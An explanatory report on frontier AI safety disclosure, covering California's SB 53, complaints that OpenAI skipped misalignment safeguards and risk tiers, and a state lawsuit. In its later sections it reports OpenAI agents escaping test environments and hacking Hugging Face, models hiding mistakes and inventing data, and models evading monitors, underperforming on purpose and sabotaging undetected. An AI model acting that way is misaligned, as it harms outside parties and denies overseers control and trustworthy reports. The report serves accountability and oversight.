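Google followed Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models. In its model card index, the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash is dated 19 May 2026, and the cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated between July and September. The index doesn't give the models' release dates, so readers can't tell from it alone whether the cards were on time. If Google still reserved external testing for its most capable models, it would have had no external testers to name in these cards.

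The next flagship was Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) announced on 30 September as "rolling out soon". Moon (2026, *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*) reported that Google had trained it to be highly capable at office work, creative writing and defending computer systems. Skill in cyber defence overlaps heavily with skill in attack, and every flagship since Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off Google's alert for attack capability, so outsiders had good reason to want the test results promptly.

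In a second post, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that Argon was available to everyone. Two hours later Google published an article on its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and the index gives the same date for the model card. Google had been promoting Argon for 13 days by then, but the documents were on time by the signatories' own test, which was public access.

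Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far longer than any document Google had published for the models in this dispute, at more than 90 pages compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It has a general section on independent external testing and separate sections on external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. It also covers subjects absent from the 2025 cards, such as whether the model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

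| Release | Public access | First safety results | Outside testers in Google's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (22 days later) | Findings in June, without names |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | Findings, without names |
| Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 (7 days later), in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | No mention |
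| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Same day | No mention |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Same day | Four sections on external testing |

The signatories wanted Google to commit to a timetable. Instead, Google has made a habit of publishing model cards on release day, which it broke once, over Deep Think. The habit seems to be slightly older than the letter. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 with a model card dated 1 August, so that card cannot have been late. PauseAI published the letter four weeks after that date. The criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring is a more plausible cause of the habit.

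## California's disclosure law and the first complaint under it, 2025 to May 2026

Before 2026, an American company that published a safety report late broke at most a voluntary promise. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, legally requires the largest developers to publish safety reports on time and to follow their own safety frameworks. Within six weeks, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

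### How SB 53 passed

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener to regulate frontier models, would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. He added the reporting requirements in July, soon after the experts published their final report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

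By then Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and OpenAI had refused to write a system card for GPT-4.1, but Wiener does not seem to have used either example. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) and the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) both reproduced his statement in support of the bill. In it he cited the experts' warnings about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but did not mention any late or missing report. In a press release on the California State Senate website, he described SB 53 as codifying companies' voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field". That phrase implies that some companies were doing less than others, but does not identify them.

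The bill's supporters had a tactical reason to avoid the subject. Thomas Woodside's group, Secure AI Project, co-sponsored SB 53, and he had criticised both Google and OpenAI that spring. But the group told legislators that the bill's demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Dwelling on companies that had not met those demands would have weakened that argument.

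The legislature came closest to mentioning the lapses when it wrote in the law's findings that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This finding fits the events of 2025 but names no company.

*California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, a news report on the July amendments, cited Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 as signs that companies had become less consistent about publishing safety reports. It did not attribute these examples to Wiener. It exaggerated Google's delay by saying that the safety report came "months after" release, which was true of the technical report but not of the first model card.

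The lapses were probably part of the background to SB 53, but the record does not show that they persuaded legislators. Several of the critics backed the bill. The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch supported it, and Encode, where Nathan Calvin is general counsel, was one of its co-sponsors.

There is even less evidence of a link for New York's RAISE Act. MultiState compared it with SB 53 because both apply only to large developers of frontier models, and Gallagher writes that both require companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Neither source connects the New York law to a particular company's missing report.

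The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53, arguing that publishing detailed reports by release day would hurt companies' competitiveness and could reveal weaknesses to attackers. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7, and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States.

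### What the law gave critics

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

| Subject | What the statute requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company must publish one, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | The company chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards |
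| Report on each new model | By the time of deployment, the company must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved | Summaries are enough, and the company need not name the evaluators |
| Misleading statements | The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following its framework | Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt |
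| Whistleblowers | The company must not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company | The section covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and does not cover disclosures to the press |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity | Only the attorney general can sue for them |

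The rule in the second row would have settled some of the arguments of 2025. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google might have argued that its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was a form of evaluation, but that would have been hard to defend when the model was open to all its free users. OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would have depended on computing power rather than on how the model compared with its rivals. Outsiders would still have struggled to check this, because the law does not require companies to publish how much computing power they used.

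Companies have more discretion over updates. A new version needs a report if it is "substantially modified", and each company explains in its own framework how it decides that. Google's Deep Think upgrade, for example, came out in February 2026, a week before its test results. The law seems to have required a report on the first day if the upgrade ran on a new frontier model, as Gallagher concluded. But if it was only a new setting on Gemini 3 Pro, as Google first said, the company could argue that no report was required.

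Legislators also dropped a requirement that would have helped with the dispute over Google's outside testers. The July version of the bill required companies to disclose when and how fully the groups they hired could examine a model before its release, and what restrictions they placed on those groups. This was close to what the British parliamentarians asked Google for the following month, although it might not have covered a government body such as UK AISI, which tests models without being a contractor. The final law also omits the Assembly committee's proposal for annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies were following their frameworks.

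Companies have to report publicly only once they deploy a model. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which the office keeps confidential. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But in August 2026 it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the request as a break with companies' usual preference for fewer rules.

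Critics cannot seek fines themselves, so they depend on the attorney general's willingness and capacity to act. Before the law passed, California's Department of Justice estimated it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out its part, and said it could not do so without new funding.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and published the system card the same day. The Midas Project therefore used the card as evidence that OpenAI had not followed its safety framework, rather than complaining that a document was missing.

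OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, a rating the company had not given any earlier model. A High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one, which used simulated networks, it succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the previous coding model. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was High.

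OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards "against misalignment" before a model rated High in cybersecurity goes into "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use within OpenAI. A model that is good at hacking might be able to get round the company's own monitoring and security. OpenAI is supposed to describe its safeguards, and the evidence that they work, in a Safeguards Report for its internal Safety Advisory Group.

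On page 29 of the card, OpenAI said that it had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months to address this danger. It conceded that because the monitoring did not work in real time, it could not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", but it thought the results suggested that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

The Midas Project used these statements to argue that OpenAI had broken SB 53, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The law requires a company to follow its framework. OpenAI had given the model a rating that required safeguards against misalignment, but did not appear to have put them in place. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company write its own plan and change it as needed.

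The inference also depends on OpenAI having used the model internally on a large scale, which is hard to doubt. OpenAI had advertised the model as "instrumental in creating itself" because its engineers used early versions to debug the training and manage the launch.

Gallagher adds that OpenAI described the High rating in the card's introduction as "activating the associated safeguards". If some of those safeguards were missing, the sentence might count as a misleading statement under SB 53. But the rest of that paragraph is about stopping outsiders from misusing the model, and OpenAI had introduced many safeguards for that purpose.

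### What the clause required

OpenAI replied that the clause did not apply to this model. In a note in the same part of the card, it wrote that it had recently realised its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model has High cybersecurity ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

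The framework gives this reading some support. Its table lists the risks of each rating in one column and the safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI describes how an autonomous model might get around its monitoring. This is the only misalignment risk listed for the rating, so it is reasonable to suppose that the misalignment safeguards are meant to address it. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI wrote that a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category might need a misalignment report. For cybersecurity, mentioning autonomy would be redundant if a High rating were enough by itself.

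But OpenAI did not include the condition in the column that lists what it must do. The framework also treats a model's lack of autonomy as one of the arguments OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report. This suggests that the company should make the argument in the report, not use it to avoid writing one.

Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, according to Gallagher. Calvin wrote that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan, and that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". His organisation co-sponsored SB 53, so it had an interest in showing that the law could be used.

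The critics have the better reading, but the text is less clear than they claim. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted on LessWrong in April 2025, concluded that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and found the role of long-range autonomy unclear. Its author was critical of OpenAI but had no stake in the dispute, which began ten months later. The review supports OpenAI's claim that the text was ambiguous, but it also shows that the company could have noticed the problem much earlier. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

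### Whether the model was autonomous

Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were required if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this ability in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts agreed. OpenAI used proxies because, as it acknowledged in the card, it had no robust tests for this ability.

Mowshowitz argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that OpenAI should have assumed the model was autonomous. The company had taken that cautious approach to hacking, which he had praised, but on autonomy it relied on the absence of proof. When Noam Brown of OpenAI criticised Anthropic's improvised reasoning for releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Calvin thought the criticism was valid but applied "with at least equal force" to OpenAI's judgement about autonomy.

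OpenAI's own card contains evidence on both sides of whether the model had long-range autonomy. In the section on hacking, the company wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers found that it was still producing new results after tens of hours of work, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security company. The framework sets a high bar for long-range autonomy, since a model must be able to carry out something like a severe cyberattack by itself, including deceiving people where necessary. OpenAI may well have been right that the model fell short of this, but it had not done the tests that would show it.

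### No public ruling, and no new wording

Nolan asked the California attorney general's office about the complaint. A representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not comment on investigations, "even to confirm or deny" that one existed.

Fortune revised Nolan's article on 10 February, the day it appeared. It changed the headline to show that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and moved the company's statement that it was complying with the law higher in the story. It also clarified that OpenAI had meant its note in the card to explain ambiguous wording. The correction was fair, because nobody had established a violation, though Fortune kept the opening claim that OpenAI "may have violated" the law.

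If the attorney general brought a case, good faith might not fully protect OpenAI, because the law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework. The penalty would probably be small, though. Nolan mentioned fines of millions of dollars, but the state would have to prove several violations to reach that sum. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not have delayed the model by even a day to avoid such a fine.

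OpenAI promised in the card to clarify its meaning in future versions of the framework. It does not seem to have done so by late July 2026, since Nolan's Fortune article of 25 July still listed protections for heavy internal use among the measures that a High rating should trigger. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, but in response to a later incident.

Calling the change a clarification also had a legal advantage, because SB 53 requires developers to publish material changes within 30 days. If the critics are right that the old rule had no autonomy condition, adding one was a material change, and mentioning it in a system card did not amount to publishing a new version of the framework.

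The Midas Project returned to the complaint in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The incident makes OpenAI's narrower reading less useful to the company, because the condition it had relied on now appeared to be met. It does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, because the models involved were newer.

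### Anthropic's two frameworks

Mowshowitz also saw a perverse incentive in the case. OpenAI faced a possible penalty because it had made a good commitment and been honest about not meeting it. A company with a vaguer framework would have given its critics much less basis for a complaint.

Anthropic had already separated its legal obligations from its more detailed promises. According to Gallagher, the company endorsed SB 53 but, just before the law took effect, published a new Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Anthropic kept its existing safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it defines levels of risk without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level.

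SB 53 allows this because it lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company applies safeguards, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The law also bans any misleading statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and that ban covers what Anthropic says about its voluntary policy.

Gallagher reports no explanation from Anthropic for having two documents. One likely reason is that a company can be fined for breaking its legal framework, so its lawyers have good cause to keep that document short and flexible. A company might also have two documents in good faith, because it may be willing to promise more in a voluntary policy if a mistake would not break the law. But the public then has no legal protection if the company drops those promises.

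In February 2026, Anthropic removed one of the most important commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Both were explaining the change to the policy, which is separate from Anthropic's SB 53 compliance document. Even if the commitment had been in that document, the law would have let Anthropic remove it, provided the company published the change and a justification.

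Gallagher wants minimum standards and independent checks. She also reports that Dean Ball, a policy writer, thinks the law's flexibility may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical rules. She accepts that legislators should not write the rules, but she does not want the companies to write them either. She points to financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards under a regulator's supervision.

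The complaint against OpenAI gave other companies a reason to copy Anthropic's arrangement. In May 2026, three months after the complaint, OpenAI published its own separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework.

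## Missing risk ratings, undisclosed incidents and a state lawsuit, June to December 2026

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law, and SB 53 required the company to follow it. In the 14 weeks after publishing the framework, OpenAI made three major releases, none with the risk ratings that the framework describes, and in September the Midas Project accused it of breaking the law again. By then, people were paying more attention to how often OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped the company's control, and how many of these incidents it had kept from the public. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incidents.

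### Four risks and three tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. It is also the public summary of a separate framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has a short document for the law and a more detailed one for everything else. OpenAI can now argue that SB 53 holds it only to the short one, but it weakened that argument by writing in the new document that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices and by referring readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases.

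The new framework covers dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It sorts them into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control. Loss of control includes models that people cannot reliably direct, change or shut down, and models that act on their own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did the same.

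For three of the categories, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability.

| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps with known methods of attack | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
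| Weapons | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes tasks with many steps, but deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs reading its reasoning | Beats the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and may evade control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect |
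| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

OpenAI called its work on manipulation "exploratory" and thought that monitoring a model after release might address manipulation better than testing it beforehand. It also called the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

The tiers in OpenAI's new framework commit the company to very little. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for particular safeguards, and the Midas Project based its February complaint on that requirement. In the new framework, OpenAI promises only measures "appropriate" to a model's abilities and says it won't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds a level that OpenAI itself decides is acceptable. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that each tier comes with its own set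 of mitigations, but the framework contains no such list.

### Three releases without a tier

In an analysis that Forlini covered for Fortune on 14 September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The group found no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, released in June, GPT-5.6, released in July, or GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, repeated his argument about GPT-5.3-Codex that a company may choose its own rules but must then follow them.

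OpenAI had rated the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and had put Astra at "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But that framework has no category for loss of control, so OpenAI had not rated that danger under either framework. The omission was awkward because OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with agents that escaped its tests. On the day Fortune published the story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation and for government help in arranging a slowdown treaty with China.

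OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". By this account, the newer framework describes work OpenAI already does, and a system card written under the Preparedness Framework satisfies both. In its statement, OpenAI did not say whether it had assigned tiers and kept them private.

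The defence is fairly good in the case of cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra, given suitable tools, can discover and exploit unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. This is close to the definition of Tier 3 in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so anyone who compares the two documents can work out the missing tier. The definitions for biological and chemical weapons also follow the framework closely. OpenAI had no tier to assign for manipulation.

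The complaint is much stronger on loss of control, though the framework's wording still gives OpenAI some room. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that when a model launches it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards "or in other reporting". It did not explicitly promise to publish the tier itself. But it also wrote, without the "where appropriate" qualifier, that it currently estimates how severe and how likely harm from loss of control would be. Either OpenAI made such an estimate for Astra and has not published it in any recognisable form, or it did not follow its framework.

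OpenAI could reply that its assessment was in the card under other names. The original Astra card has long chapters on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and on how well people can monitor it. According to OpenAI's contents list, these include tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, in which Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also described the precautions it took before its staff could use the model widely, including alignment tests that could block internal use and monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work.

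The missing rating doesn't mean that OpenAI had ignored the danger. But readers still needed one, because the evidence in the card was mixed and OpenAI did not say what it concluded from that evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. A model belongs in Tier 2 if it "reliably" evades detection and can match an expert on long tasks, and in Tier 1 if it deceives only when heavily prompted. Astra seems to fall near the boundary between the two tiers.

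OpenAI had opportunities to add the missing tier when it updated the Astra card. The card's change log has six entries, four of them later than Fortune's article, and none mentions a tier. On 22 September OpenAI corrected some health results, noted that it had updated several alignment tests, and added an appendix on two related models. On 29 September it added another appendix, on a product called Dots. In the two earlier entries, from 9 September, OpenAI revised what it had written about alignment, adding in one that seeing no failures in its tests does not prove a model reliable in other settings.

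The next major card was OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, two months after the complaint. It again assesses the model in the Preparedness Framework's categories of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section review of the card, lists no rating for loss of control among its subjects. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept its position that the older ratings are enough.

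The November card came closer to covering the gap because OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, and the company's loss-of-control tiers include the risks of self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released to the public with that rating, and Mowshowitz gave the company credit "for admitting this rather than dodging". But the missing loss-of-control tier mattered more than it had in September, because OpenAI also disclosed that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some checks on its reasoning.

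Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, so fines for three releases would probably total no more than $3 million. OpenAI could have avoided the argument by adding a line to each card.

### What OpenAI had to report, and to whom

In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outsiders later identified similar attacks on other organisations. Critics then began to ask for a prompt public account of what had gone wrong inside OpenAI, which a system card does not normally contain.

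OpenAI had not promised to disclose incidents publicly. Its Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to investigate incidents, determine whether the law requires it to report them, and report to the "appropriate authorities" within the legal deadlines. OpenAI also says it will consider whether any other outreach is "advisable", but does not mention the public.

The laws mostly concern reports to officials. Quiroz-Gutierrez explains that under SB 53 a company generally has 15 days to alert California's regulators when loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to one, leads to injury or damage. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company would probably not have to report an agent that hides a mistake in its work or gets out of a test without hurting anyone.

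The EU code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI signed the code in full, and that the code's safety chapter has applied since August 2025. A company has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and some other serious harms within 15 days. These reports also go to officials.

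OpenAI's handling of a second case, known as the wiki incident, showed how much this left to the company to decide. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said that the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation, which does not address the claim that its leaders hid the incident.

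OpenAI said the two cases were different. It had treated the Hugging Face attack as a conventional security incident, with established procedures, because another company had suffered the consequences. The wiki incident had looked more like a research finding. The Next Web accepted that this distinction was real. But the distinction is hard to apply to an incident on the public internet, where people outside OpenAI could come across what the agents had done.

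The company added that neither it nor the wider AI field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed a code with deadlines. Both points have some force. The code covers serious incidents, and much of what researchers call misalignment causes no serious harm. The industry had no common rule for publishing those cases, but OpenAI did not need one to disclose a case of its own.

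OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo. It contrasted incidents with the "misalignment properties" of its models, a fair description of what its system cards had covered until then. A card reports how a model behaved in tests the company designed, and may not mention unplanned events in training, especially those involving a model the company never releases. OpenAI promised a reporting framework within weeks and said it was already working with dozens of regulators around the world.

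### Six disclosures and two deadlines

On 16 September, OpenAI published six safety incidents and said it was introducing a process for raising safety issues inside the company, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The incidents involved models that hid their mistakes or made up data, according to Constantin (2026) in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. The Associated Press described the publications as reports on "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows to track it* (2026).

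These disclosures were useful because outsiders could not have found most of this behaviour. The behaviour differed from the attack on Hugging Face, because a model that invents data misleads its user, while an agent that breaks into another company's systems harms people who never agreed to take part in a test. Readers could therefore learn little from the six reports about how often such break-ins had happened.

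OpenAI also set itself voluntary reporting deadlines of six and twelve business days, or at least eight and sixteen calendar days, slightly longer than the EU code's five and fifteen. This is still an improvement, because OpenAI previously had no deadline for incidents that the law did not cover. Outsiders now have a date to check, as they did when xAI promised to finish its safety framework within three months. But they can only check the deadline for incidents they know about, so they won't see that a report is late if OpenAI never notices the event or decides it doesn't count.

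The critics deserve considerable credit for the new process. OpenAI did not concede that standards were overdue until after reports of the wiki incident, and it produced them within the period it had promised. It also had other reasons to act, since regulators in several places were already asking about the incidents.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted companies to be required to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or reaching confidential information. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity rules throughout development.

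Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in controlling AI systems, suspected that the proposal would also help OpenAI against its competitors. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that staff, technology and review committees all cost money, and that "smaller upstarts" would find this hardest to afford. The rules could then work as a "moat" around companies that already had these in place. OpenAI wrote that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which supports his point about expense. It had made the same argument in 2025, when it warned Governor Newsom that young companies, unlike large firms, often could not absorb the costs of regulation.

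The suspicion is reasonable, but its strength depends on who would have to follow the new rules. Few startups come near the revenue threshold for SB 53's main duties. Kimura's concern would be much stronger if California extended the rules to smaller developers, as he feared it might eventually do. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if the suspicion was correct.

The request had a more obvious limit as a response to the complaints about secrecy, because monitoring alone would not tell the public anything. A company could monitor every model it trains and report what the law requires to the state without publishing anything. Monitoring would help OpenAI notice an incident, which it badly needed to do if, as the state later alleged, it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim.

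### The subpoena and the lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, two weeks after the six disclosures. On 16 November he sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it oversees.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the state alleges, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already left their test environment. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It makes these allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has yet to prove them.

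According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made 27 incidents public.

The two numbers may not measure the same thing. The six September cases involved hidden mistakes and invented data, which many people would not call a loss of control. If the 27 include such cases, the public had heard of even fewer escapes than that figure suggests. Some of the 80 may also have been trivial, such as an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have. Only OpenAI could clarify this, and the state alleges that it has not done so even in private.

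Bonta accuses OpenAI of "stonewalling". He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of already public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing selected incidents to outsiders. By his account, OpenAI gave investigators a total but withheld the details they would need to check it.

### Older laws instead of SB 53

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and public nuisance as legal grounds, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance, a much older idea, covers conditions harmful to a whole community and lets public officials ask a court to end them.

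The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under the unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that its assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misled the public. Both allegations describe conduct similar to what SB 53 forbids, and the first is very close to what the Midas Project had been saying since February.

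The older laws suit these facts in some ways. SB 53 requires most of its public reports only when a company deploys a model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions. The older laws also let the state seek more than fines. Its complaint asks for an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models, and for abatement of the alleged nuisance.

The disadvantage of suing under other laws is that the courts may not say what SB 53 means. They could leave undecided whether a company must publish every rating its framework describes, or whether it may explain an unclear clause after breaking it. Suing under other laws is one of California's choices in putting SB 53 into practice, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment published six days before the lawsuit, argues that such choices will have effects across the United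 States and abroad.

The case could also change the legal risk of publishing safety documents. If a court finds that OpenAI's assurances about its test environments were misleading, other companies will have to consider whether their published claims could be used against them under ordinary business law. They might respond by making those claims more accurate, but they might equally publish shorter and vaguer documents, which Mowshowitz thought the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint also gave companies an incentive to do.

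Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, asked OpenAI for comment on the day of the lawsuit and reported no reply. The company's earlier statements suggest its defence will include the claims that the field had no settled standard for reporting incidents, that its lawyers had not discouraged an investigation, and that it was working with regulators. The last claim is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas, though a company facing a lawsuit has ordinary legal reasons to be careful about what it hands over.

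### Three dismissals

Between the subpoena and the lawsuit, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company announced on 9 October that it had fired them for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

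The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with the outside evaluator METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what information the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company may have good reasons to restrict details of an unreleased model or an unrepaired security flaw, even from a trusted evaluator. Korbak's account is still worrying for anyone who relies on external testing. METR had already said that limited time and access kept it from robustly assessing o3, and an evaluator in that position depends on company staff to tell it what to look for.

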